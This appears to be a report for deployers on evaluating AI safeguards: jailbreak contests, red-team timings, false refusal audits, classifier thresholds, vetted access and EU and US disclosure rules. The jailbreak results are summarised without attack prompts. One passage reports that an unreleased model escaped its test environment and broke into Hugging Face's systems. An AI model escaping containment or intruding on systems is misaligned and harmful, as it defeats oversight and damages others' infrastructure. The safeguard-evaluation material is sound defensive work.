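The company gets many of its attacks from public contests in which participants don't know which model they are attacking. In the contest held from 16 to 27 November, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest of the 24 models to break, and 11.4% succeeded against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest. Success varies widely between participants, which contest averages don't show. In totals covering 26 models, Gray Swan counted 4,508 red teamers, of whom 1,179 succeeded at least once, breaking models 157,308 times in all.

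On 1 December 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index, which scores how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines four public tests, one adapted from FORTRESS, with a new test of common jailbreak techniques. It covers harms that almost everyone condemns, such as weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and child abuse, and leaves out matters of judgement such as political bias.

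The score is an average that gives more weight to refusing harmful requests than to answering harmless ones. Suppose refusals count twice as much (the weights and results here are invented). A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones would score 89. One that refuses 92% and answers 96% would score 93, although it lets through eight times as many harmful requests. A deployer worried about serious misuse should look at the refusal rate under attack separately.

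The UK's AI Security Institute measures how long its own experts need to circumvent a model's safeguards. In December 2025 it reported a 40-fold improvement between two models, a rise from minutes to several hours according to the UK government. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the institute's red team, gives times ranging from about 30 minutes to about five hours for the latest models from different developers. The team needed only around ten minutes for some kinds of request, because developers had concentrated their defences on a subset of misuse. A deployer therefore can't assume that a model with strong defences against biological weapons is equally good at refusing to write abusive text.

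More recently, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the team got past the cybersecurity safeguards of the then-newest ChatGPT in about six hours. The institute passes its findings to the companies, which try to fix the problems, so a published attack may no longer work by the time a deployer reads about it.

### Why the results can disagree

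The Times article appeared in late May. Five weeks later, FAR.AI began testing and found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, and in mid-July it found none for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI may have strengthened its safeguards in between, but the same system could also have produced both the institute's success and FAR.AI's failure. The institute's experts could adapt their attack for six hours, while FAR.AI sent prompts it had written in advance. The institute's success was also against cybersecurity safeguards, and it may not have required a strategy that worked on three quarters of FAR.AI's requests.

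The same model can rank differently under identical attacks, depending on how success is measured. If each of FAR.AI's combinations worked on half of the requests in each domain, the model would have no universal jailbreaks and would tie for first place with a model that refused everything. But the attack success rate per attempt would be 50%, which would put the model last in a ranking like Gray Swan's.

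Tests also differ in the endpoints they use. FAR.AI tested closed models through their developers' own APIs. Artificial Analysis does the same for closed models but runs open-weight models on its own machines without classifiers, reasoning that a motivated attacker could do so too. This comparison is right for someone worried about what strangers can do with a downloaded model. However, the open-weight scores are too pessimistic for a deployer that runs the model behind a good classifier, and the closed-model scores may be too optimistic for a deployer that accesses the model through a route with fewer safeguards.

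A deployer should therefore start with the comparison whose harm, attacker and route are closest to those it faces, even if another is more recent or covers more models. If several comparisons with different methods rank the same model near the bottom, that is good evidence of a weakness. Agreement that a model ranks near the top is weaker evidence of strength, since all the comparisons may have left out the same attack.

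### What a deployer can test itself

A deployer can do a lot of testing without specialists if its staff can recognise the harms. For the homework app, two or three people could write a few hundred requests for sexual content, harassment or help with cheating, in the languages and style its students use. They would send these through the finished product, including its filters, and read every answer that wasn't a refusal. Other colleagues could then spend a few hours trying to get past the safeguards, changing their approach as they go.

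MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, has a useful design for the fixed part of such a test. Its jailbreak benchmark first measures a system's safety on ordinary harmful requests, then applies publicly known attacks and reports the difference as a resilience gap, for each hazard and overall. The gap can mislead without the baseline. A system that fails on 2% of requests normally and 12% under attack has a gap of 10 percentage points, while one that fails on 30% and 35% has a gap of 5 points but is far less safe.

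Developers are most likely to have patched known attacks, so safeguards that block them may still fail against new ones. Known attacks are mainly useful because the deployer can repeat the test after every change to the model, the system prompt or a filter. The deployer should keep its own test requests private and replace some of them regularly. It should also run harmless requests each time, since a stricter filter can block more attacks simply by refusing more of everything.

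A deployer needs outside specialists to test safeguards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or advanced cyberattacks. Ordinary staff can't tell whether a detailed answer about a pathogen is correct, and a successful test would leave the company holding dangerous instructions. Even FAR.AI, whose main business is AI safety, paid two outside firms to check its technical requests. A deployer also needs specialists if it expects funded experts to attack its product, because a failed attempt by its own staff would be very weak evidence of what those experts could do.

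Most deployers will have to rely on published results for these harms. FAR.AI offers the full version of its report to governments, AI safety institutes, leading developers and established security researchers, which excludes a typical company. A deployer that hires a specialist should agree in the contract on the exact system to be tested, the hours and the definition of success. It should also ask the specialist to report every attempt, including failures, because a list of successful jailbreaks doesn't show how hard they were to find.

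## Measuring what safeguards cost legitimate users

Running harmless requests through a system is easy, but the resulting false refusal rate depends heavily on which requests the testers choose.

### Look-alike requests and real traffic

XSTest and OR-Bench, two public test sets, use harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. XSTest pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones of similar structure. One safe prompt asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports that Llama 2 replied that it couldn't advise on harming a living being. OR-Bench uses borderline requests. Llama-3-8B refused one that asked for help with a website for debatable content and free speech.

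False refusal tests that use only borderline requests leave out the ordinary requests that make up most traffic. Suppose a model refuses 10% of borderline harmless requests and 0.01% of all other harmless ones. If 1% of a product's harmless traffic is borderline, the false refusal rate is about 0.11%. In a toxicology product where half the harmless traffic is borderline, the same model's rate is about 5%. Benchmark scores are useful for comparing models, but a deployer needs data from its own traffic to estimate how often the model will wrongly refuse its users.

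Figures from real traffic can also be misread. At launch, Anthropic said that Claude Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct flags, though a security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief took it for a false positive rate. It also counts a whole session if a single request is flagged. If each session has 50 requests and flags are independent, 5% of sessions corresponds to about 0.1% of requests. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded an intervention on about 8% of its benchmark tasks, mostly science questions.

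Averages also don't show which users are affected most. According to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, a researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling reported that safeguards intervened on the first turn of essentially every session, even when he had typed only a greeting. Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

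### An audit of 21 models

In a May 2026 audit, Al Hasan and Biswas measured both false refusals and harmful answers in open-weight models. They count 21 models, but their results table lists 22. The models have 7 to 72 billion parameters and come from developers in the US, Europe, China, the Middle East, India, Korea and Japan. The prompts came from XSTest, OR-Bench and two test sets about demographic groups (ToxiGen and BOLD). Two language models judged more than 7.1 million answers, labelling each as a refusal, safe help or unsafe help. The table shows some of the results.

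| Model | Harmless requests refused, OR-Bench | Harmful requests answered unsafely, OR-Bench | Harmless requests refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | 1.56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 4.22% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% | 8.89% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 0.44% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.26% | 4.36% | 0.67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 0.00% |

Across the models, the correlation between refusing harmless requests and answering harmful ones unsafely was −0.03. Airavata refused the most harmless requests and still gave unsafe answers to nearly 12% of harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both. A high refusal rate is therefore poor evidence of safety. With so few models, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41. The finding also applies only to comparisons between models, since a stricter threshold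 within one system still reduces unsafe answers but increases refusals of harmless requests.

A model's measured refusal rate on harmless requests depends heavily on the benchmark. Airavata refused 41% of harmless requests on OR-Bench but under 2% on XSTest, so a deployer that ran only XSTest would have thought the model unusually permissive.

The two judges agreed much more closely about refusals than about harm. Their estimates of each model's false refusal rate had a correlation of 0.990, compared with 0.356 for harmful compliance. For Llama-3.1-8B on ToxiGen, they estimated false refusals at 8.61% and 8.71%, but harmful answers at 0.11% and 1.12%. They disagreed mainly about answers that added a disclaimer or helped only indirectly. One of the researchers reviewed 50 disagreements and sided with one judge in 47 cases and the other in 41. Because these add up to more than 50, the review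 must have merged some of the labels, and it is little evidence of which judge is better. A deployer can reasonably let an automated grader count false refusals, but people should read the answers that might be harmful.

Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that refusal behaviour is stable within a family of models, but their own table only weakly supports this. The false refusal rate on OR-Bench fell from 11.12% for Llama-3-8B to 3.67% for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.26% for Llama-3.3-70B, so it's safer to test the exact version being deployed.

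Some groups of users fare worse than average. On ToxiGen, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, nearly twice its overall rate. The audit used only English prompts and tested models without classifiers, so it can't show how many more harmless prompts classifiers would block.

### Claude Fable 5 and its fallback

Classifiers caused most of the refusals that made Claude Fable 5 hard to evaluate. The switch to a less capable Opus model described earlier, called a fallback, happens by default in Anthropic's own apps, but API customers have to set it up themselves, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains. Until they do, when a classifier blocks a request, their app gets a normal success code and a stop reason, but no answer from another model.

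The testing company Vals AI found very high refusal rates on biology and cybersecurity questions, so it ran Fable 5 with Claude Opus 4.8 as the fallback. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the pair scored 93.18% and ranked second. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56% and the rank to 94th, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. This gap means Opus 4.8 correctly answered about 38% of the questions after Fable 5 refused them, so Fable 5 refused at least that share of what are essentially exam questions.

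A deployer would get roughly the higher score with the fallback set up and the lower score without it. This difference would not have been apparent from Vals AI's overall index, which fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

The fallback barely reduced accuracy on GPQA because Opus 4.8 answered the questions nearly as well as Fable 5. It may reduce performance more on long tasks. In Agents' Last Exam, a test of such tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 did alone and 17.6% on tasks the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, though the diverted tasks may also have been harder. The safeguards hardly affect other kinds of work. For example, Endor Labs, a software security company, saw no refusals in 200 security-related coding tasks.

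Later versions intervene less. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes part of the drop in cybersecurity interventions to a rule change: Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 was prohibited from doing. Requests for penetration testing (authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses) and for writing exploits still fall back to an Opus model, and the same fallback rules apply to version 5.2.

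Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) shows that the remaining performance loss varies widely by benchmark. Counting fallbacks as failures lowered the overall index by about one point, from 67.87% to 66.85%. On SRE Bench, 74% of tasks needed the fallback, and the score fell from 22.90% to 10.69%. For GPQA Diamond, Vals AI published only the score with the fallback, 93.43%, so it isn't clear how much the 55.56% has improved.

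The software around a model can affect how often it refuses as much as the model's version does. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, found that Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time on one biology benchmark when run through a tool called Pi, and 16.8% through Claude Code. A deployer should therefore count refusals in its finished product. Anthropic's API reports which classifier blocked a request, so the deployer can count blocks by category and have someone read a sample. To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic charges the deployer for requests blocked by its biology classifier, even when the user gets no output.

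Deployers can count a safeguard's interventions only if they can see them. At launch, one Fable 5 safeguard limited the model's help with developing frontier language models and gave users no notice when it did so. The software developer Simon Willison recorded that Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible after an outcry.

### The complaint from defenders

Defenders and attackers do much of the same work, such as taking malware apart or checking whether a flaw is exploitable. A safeguard that blocks this work slows down defenders, while attackers can use an open-weight model that doesn't refuse. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) supports this argument with an incident from July 2026. An unreleased OpenAI model, being tested with its safeguards removed, escaped its test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. When Hugging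 Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, the model refused. The company had to switch to an open-weight model, which delayed its response. Most companies lack the expertise to switch that fast.

Others report milder problems. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted his routine incident response and forensic work.

Many of the people who complain about safeguards have a commercial interest in looser ones or in alternatives to the leading models. Bianco writes for the security research arm of Cisco, which sells security products, and SANS sells courses to the people who use these tools. Joseph Perla, whose customers' complaints Axios reported, runs a service for switching between models. Even so, safeguards hindered legitimate work in the Hugging Face case.

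Bianco also argues that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. If so, a prepared defender can switch to one and lose little. But if the gap is still large, the safeguards on the best models keep something valuable from attackers. The complaint is therefore most convincing for defenders who can't switch quickly, and for tasks where attackers can already get the same help from other models. In June 2026 Anthropic found that every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit demonstration that researchers had got from Fable 5 with a jailbreak. It still trained a new classifier to block the technique, even though this meant flagging more ordinary coding.

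Anthropic deliberately blocks requests it knows are probably harmless. This safety margin makes it less likely to miss a dangerous request, and it means a minor jailbreak reaches only the probably harmless material inside the margin. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. Legitimate and dangerous work can also look the same. For example, makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against.

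Developers can also give defenders a model's results without giving them access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a tool that scans a customer's code with Mythos 5 and suggests patches, but doesn't let the customer prompt the model. This helps a company fix its own software, but it wouldn't have helped Hugging Face investigate a break-in.

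### Access for vetted users

Security staff who need to prompt the model directly can apply for looser safeguards. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers:

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |
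| Applicants | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations, reviewed with the US government |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Main requirements | Identity or business check, multi-factor login, API keys replaced at least weekly | Also background checks, company-controlled devices and evidence of testing work | Also single sign-on, managed devices and authority to test such systems |
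| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

The burden is heaviest for small firms. A testing company without a recognised accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. From 15 December 2026, even the Defense tier will prohibit long-lived API keys. Members must also normally accept data retention and may still encounter some refusals.

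Approval initially covers only an organisation's own systems. A firm that works for clients needs separate approval for each service. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products whose users can prompt the model, so a deployer can't use this route to offer its customers a security chatbot. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) also describes a more cautious approach to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Since even the fastest review takes about two days, a security team should apply before it has an incident.

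OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. It considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. The last criterion may favour large organisations. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first gave its newest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small number of approved customers. Anthropic has worked with the US government to develop a separate programme for biologists.

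### Choosing a threshold by cost

A deployer that controls a classifier's threshold can put a cost on each kind of mistake and look for the lowest total:

total cost = M × missed harmful requests + F × false refusals

M is the cost of one missed harmful request, and F is the cost of one false refusal. In this invented example, a service gets a million requests a month, 100 of them harmful, and F is $2 in lost time and support.

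| Threshold | Missed | False refusals | Total if M = $100 | Total if M = $1,000 | Total if M = $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 100 | $4,200 | $40,200 | $400,200 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 500 | **$3,000** | $21,000 | $201,000 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 3,000 | $7,000 | **$16,000** | $106,000 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 20,000 | $40,500 | $45,000 | **$90,000** |

The best threshold falls from 0.7 to 0.3 as M, the cost of a missed request, rises. Moving from 0.5 to 0.3 catches five more harmful requests and adds 17,000 false refusals, or 3,400 for each additional request caught. At $2 per false refusal, the move is worthwhile only if M exceeds $6,800, so the deployer doesn't need a precise value for M. The counts should come from the whole system, because other layers also add false refusals.

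For a single request with probability p of being harmful, blocking is cheaper on average if

p > F / (F + M)

With M at $1,000, the break-even probability of harm is about 0.2%, so it makes sense to block even a request that is 99% likely to be harmless. Anthropic's safety margin follows this logic, which is why a well-chosen threshold can still produce mostly false flags, as in the earlier classifier example. The rule requires a real probability of harm, and a classifier's raw score usually isn't one.

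Sending flagged requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them lowers the cost of wrongly flagging a request. If a weaker answer costs the user $0.20, the best threshold for an M of $1,000 drops from 0.5 to 0.3, provided that the weaker model can't give the harmful help.

The $2 figure is an average, and it would greatly understate the cost of a refusal to someone investigating a break-in. If a refusal costs that person $5,000 and M is $10,000, the break-even probability is 33%, compared with 0.02% for ordinary users. No single threshold suits both groups, so a deployer that serves both should verify the investigators and give them a separate setting.

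## What developers should disclose, and how to read it

A deployer can count the false refusals in its own product, but only the developer knows which classifiers run behind its API, what it trained them to catch, and how long expert attackers needed to get past them. Developers publish part of this in system cards. Laws in Europe and the United States also require some disclosure, mostly for regulators and the public. A deployer that wants the rest has to ask the developer for it.

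### Nine things a deployer needs to know

| What the developer should disclose | What a useful answer contains | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Layers active on each access route | Every check on this API, platform or download, and what happens when one is down | Which route to use and which layers to add |
| Harms and languages covered | Coverage of each layer, by harm and by language | Whether the product's main risks need a separate safeguard |
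| Test design and attacker effort | The attackers' skill, hours, tools and number of attempts, and whether they adapted | Whether the tests resemble the attackers this product will face |
| Results with uncertainty | Numbers of successes and attempts, with and without safeguards | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| False refusals | The rate per request on realistic traffic, by subject | Whether the product will work for its users, and whether it needs a fallback model |
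| Known weaknesses | The type of harm, its severity and any planned fix | Whether to launch, wait or leave out a feature |
| Changes since testing | A dated list covering the model, classifiers and thresholds | Whether to repeat the deployer's own tests |
| Who tested | Names, who paid, what access they had and whether they could publish | How far to trust the results |
| How failures are reported | A contact, a response time and a policy on warning other customers | How much monitoring the deployer needs of its own |

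How a developer answers questions about known weaknesses is probably the best test of its candour. As of December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute had found a way past the guardrails of every system it had tested, so a developer that lists no weaknesses either hasn't looked hard enough or isn't disclosing what it found.

Language coverage is easy to overlook. For example, a deployer who saw only the English results for Llama Guard 4 would expect far better protection for Spanish-speaking users than the model provides.

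### How to read a published result

Suppose a hypothetical system card claims that a model's safeguards block 99% of harmful biology requests. If the testers sent 200 requests and two got through, the true failure rate could plausibly be from 0.1% to 3.6%. If they sent each request only once, the result doesn't show what a persistent user could achieve. And if the model alone refuses 97% of the requests, the classifiers stop only two thirds of what the model lets through.

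Averages can also hide a model's worst behaviour. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. They altered each item in five ways. Four changed its wording or framing, and the fifth placed it in a simulated work setting with documents and a conversation history. Scores fell by 14 to 37 points when they counted a model's worst response to each item instead of its average.

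Some of this drop comes from scoring each item by the worst of five results. A model with an independent 95% chance of responding safely to each form would score 95 on average but only about 77 (100 × 0.95^5) in the worst case. Some altered items may also have changed in meaning, since a blind check found that only 83% of a sample preserved the original harm. But a real attacker can reword a request too, so the worst-case figure is the better guide for a deployer that expects persistent users.

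Emmerson and colleagues also asked 21 people to explore their results online. Twenty felt they understood what a score represented, but only ten felt they understood what it didn't represent. The sample was small and the answers were self-reported, but the same problem could easily affect someone comparing system cards. It helps to list, next to each published score, the harms, languages, routes and attackers that the test left out.

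### What the EU requires developers to tell deployers

The EU's AI Act uses different terms from this report. When a company builds a homework app on a foundation model, the Act calls the model's developer the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, the company the "provider" of an AI system, and a school that uses the app a "deployer". The Act's main duty to share information requires the model's developer to inform the company that builds the app, but not the school.

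Article 53(1)(b) of the EU AI Act requires a developer to prepare documentation, keep it up to date and make it available to companies that intend to integrate its model. The documentation must give these companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own obligations under the Act. The developer can still protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the text as of 27 July 2026.

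The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum contents:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the systems it can go into
- the acceptable use policies, release date, distribution methods and licence
- the architecture, number of parameters, and types and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the software, infrastructure and instructions needed for integration
- information about the data used for training, testing and validation, where applicable

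This list doesn't cover classifiers, refusal rates or resistance to jailbreaks. A developer could supply every item, including the uses its policy bans, without telling the deployer which of those uses the system blocks. A deployer who wants more information can best argue from the general requirement to explain the model's limitations. A safeguard that fails in Spanish is a limitation of the product, but a developer could reply that the Act means limitations of the model and that a separate classifier isn't part of the model.

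The developer must also document its testing process and evaluation results, but it has to share these only with the Commission's AI Office and national authorities, on request. Developers who openly publish a model's weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from both documentation duties unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. A company that downloads a small open model may therefore have no right to any of this documentation.

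### The EU's code for the most advanced models

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) asks for much more in its safety and security chapter, which the Commission says concerns only the small number of companies whose models pose systemic risk. A developer that signs commits to safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, and must take into account how it releases the model. The code is voluntary, and signing it doesn't conclusively prove compliance with the Act.

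Before release, the developer sends the AI Office a Model Report, which contains much of what a deployer would want to see:

- every safety measure, how it meets the robustness requirement, and its limitations
- the versions on offer and how their safeguards differ
- the topics the model should refuse, and the system prompt
- the relevant test results, how the developer obtained them, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test
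- available reports from outside evaluators

The developer may redact this report only where national security law requires it. If the developer deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its safety case, it must update the report before releasing the change. It must normally provide an update at least every six months for its most capable models.

Deployers don't get the Model Report. The public gets a summary with "high-level descriptions" of the risk assessment and the safeguards, but only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The developer can remove anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* covers information for deployers, but it leaves the additional documentation for systemic-risk models to the safety chapter, which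 lets the AI Office request a detailed description of the safeguards.

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. The AI Office can now request information, test models, require changes and have a model withdrawn. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that the office prefers to start with technical discussions and that most of the relevant developers have signed the code.

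The amended EU AI Act still requires developers to inform companies that build on their models. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes amendments of 27 July 2026 that delay several other obligations, including those for high-risk AI systems. Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, so a deployer using an older model may have to wait for its documentation.

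### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), it mainly requires certain developers of large models to publish how they govern and reduce risks, be more open about how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and report some safety incidents. The California Legislature's digest adds that large developers must publish transparency reports and that incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

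New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, a substantially different one that follows California's law in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

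The final text on the New York State Senate's website applies to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. With each new model, the developer must publish a report that gives the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also publish a framework that describes how it applies safeguards and uses outsiders to assess them.

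A deployer can learn from these documents whether a developer has outsiders test its safeguards. But the law doesn't require developers to disclose attack success rates, false refusal rates or a breakdown by access route. They must list the languages a model supports, though its classifiers may not handle all of them well. They must also publish a new report for a substantially modified model, but updating a separate classifier may not require one, even if the update suddenly changes a deployer's protection.

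The law's definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. This excludes sexual content in a homework app, and it may also exclude a cyberattack that a person directs step by step.

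New York's rule on redactions is a useful model for deployers. A developer may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must keep the full version for five years and, where security permits, describe what kind of information it removed and why. If a developer won't answer a deployer's question, the deployer can privately ask it to state what it is withholding and why.

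Deployers can't sue under the New York law. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. The new office in the Department of Financial Services can also act against a developer that lacks a current statement of its ownership and contacts, gives false information in it, or doesn't pay its share of the office's costs on time. Under the law, a large developer can still argue that someone else, possibly the deployer, was responsible for a harm. A deployer should therefore get the developer's important answers written into their contract, so that the deployer can enforce them itself.

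| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What a deployer gets | What only authorities get |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XII | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 | Documentation on capabilities, limitations, use policies and integration | Testing process and evaluation results, on request |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Voluntary, for the most advanced models | The public summary, if there is one | The Model Report, almost unredacted |
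| California's SB 53 | In force | The same published frameworks and reports as everyone else | Incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | The same published frameworks and reports as everyone else | Incident reports and summaries of risks from the developer's internal use |

Only Article 53 is written with deployers in mind, and it requires developers to disclose the least about safeguards. The two state laws rely mainly on public disclosure. The California Legislature acknowledges in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that safety will also depend on developers taking due care. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) describes the law as a limited foundation and asks whether disclosure is an adequate response to catastrophic risk.

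*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, published by the US advocacy group ARI in summer 2026, goes further and argues that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. This is a fair criticism of the state laws, which mostly require developers to keep promises they wrote themselves, but it is too broad because the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, and several federal proposals were under discussion when ARI wrote.

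### What two recent system cards offer

Two system cards from September 2026 show how much developers disclose voluntarily. Both companies have since released newer models, so a deployer should check the same points in the card for the version it uses.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes the safeguard layers and test design well. It explains how a fast classifier passes conversations to a slower one, when the system pauses an answer, and why some accounts are treated more strictly. OpenAI's jailbreak tests included attackers that it hadn't used in training, but it built those attackers itself and switched off its production classifiers for the tests. The results therefore measure only the model's refusals. A deployer still needs to know how often harmful help gets through the whole system.

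The same goes for the card's biology scores. The score of 0.998 for safe handling of severe requests is also hard to interpret without knowing how many requests were tested. One failure in 500 requests would produce that score, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.1%.

Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more useful on known weaknesses. It reports where Mythos 5.1 did worse than other Claude models. For example, Mythos 5.1 was more likely to accept unverifiable claims of authorisation, so a deployer can test requests in which users claim to be doctors or security staff.

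A system card describes a model at release, but the model's safeguards keep changing afterward. For example, Anthropic announced its August changes to Fable 5's biology safeguards in a separate post, so someone who read only the original card would have misjudged how often the model handed over biology questions. A deployer should have someone follow the developer's announcements and note the date of each change.

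Long sections on dangerous capabilities can make a model card look more informative about safeguards than it is. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests. The three reports were among the most detailed of their time. But these tests measure what a model knows or can do, and a developer can report them in full while explaining very little about the safeguards that limit users' access to those capabilities.

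General transparency scores have a similar problem. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scoring project led by Stanford researchers, gave developers an average of 40 out of 100 in its December 2025 edition, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The index changed some of its criteria and added new companies, which may explain part of the fall. The total score also covers training data, computing power and much else, so a deployer can't use it to rank developers by how well they explain their safeguards. Deployers should look at the individual entries on mitigations instead.

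### When a safety claim depends on the safeguards

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it can't do anything very dangerous, or because safeguards stop people from using its dangerous capabilities. The second argument needs much better evidence about the safeguards. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog from about August 2025, points out that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all switched to the second argument for biology within about three months. All four acknowledged that their most powerful models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons.

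According to the post, OpenAI and especially Anthropic gave a reasonable outline of their plans and decent evidence of robustness, but it is doubtful that their safeguards were always switched on, and the evidence doesn't amount to a complete safety case. Google DeepMind's report contained almost no information about its safeguards and didn't even specify that it used classifiers to block harmful outputs. xAI wrote that it had deployed "filters" without explaining what they were or how well they worked. It also reported that its model answered at most 1% of harmful requests under a jailbreak, although the model did answer a direct question about making a chemical weapon. Still, according to the post, xAI may have had narrow safeguards that were effective within their limits.

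This criticism is more than a year old, and Google has since published detailed research on the probes it uses in Gemini. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues found universal jailbreaks in at least one domain for the Google and xAI models they tested, but none for the Anthropic and OpenAI models. Google and xAI were also the two companies with the thinnest disclosure, though with only four companies, that match would occur by chance one time in six. The result is weak evidence that poor disclosure predicts poor safeguards, but it gives a deployer no reason to assume that a developer that discloses little has strong ones.

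### GovAI's proposal for a common standard

Even developers that publish a lot use different tests, so a deployer can't easily compare one developer with another. The industry also hasn't agreed on what counts as good protection. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) lists kinds of safeguards but doesn't recommend a combination, because measuring how well they withstand new attacks is an open research problem.

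*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, which GovAI published in June 2026, makes seven recommendations to address this:

1. Report how safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, with separate results for each category of biological risk and the rate of false refusals on harmless prompts.
2. Report robustness in a standard way, including how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs once they have.
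3. Report whether the safeguards are adequate for each major deployment configuration instead of once per model.
4. Specify how the requirements get stricter as a model becomes more helpful for biological misuse, even within one capability tier.
5. Report how the developer reassesses and updates its safeguards when new findings emerge.
6. Introduce trusted-access programmes for vetted researchers as models become more scientifically capable.
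7. Add other oversight to make up for any restrictions that these programmes relax.

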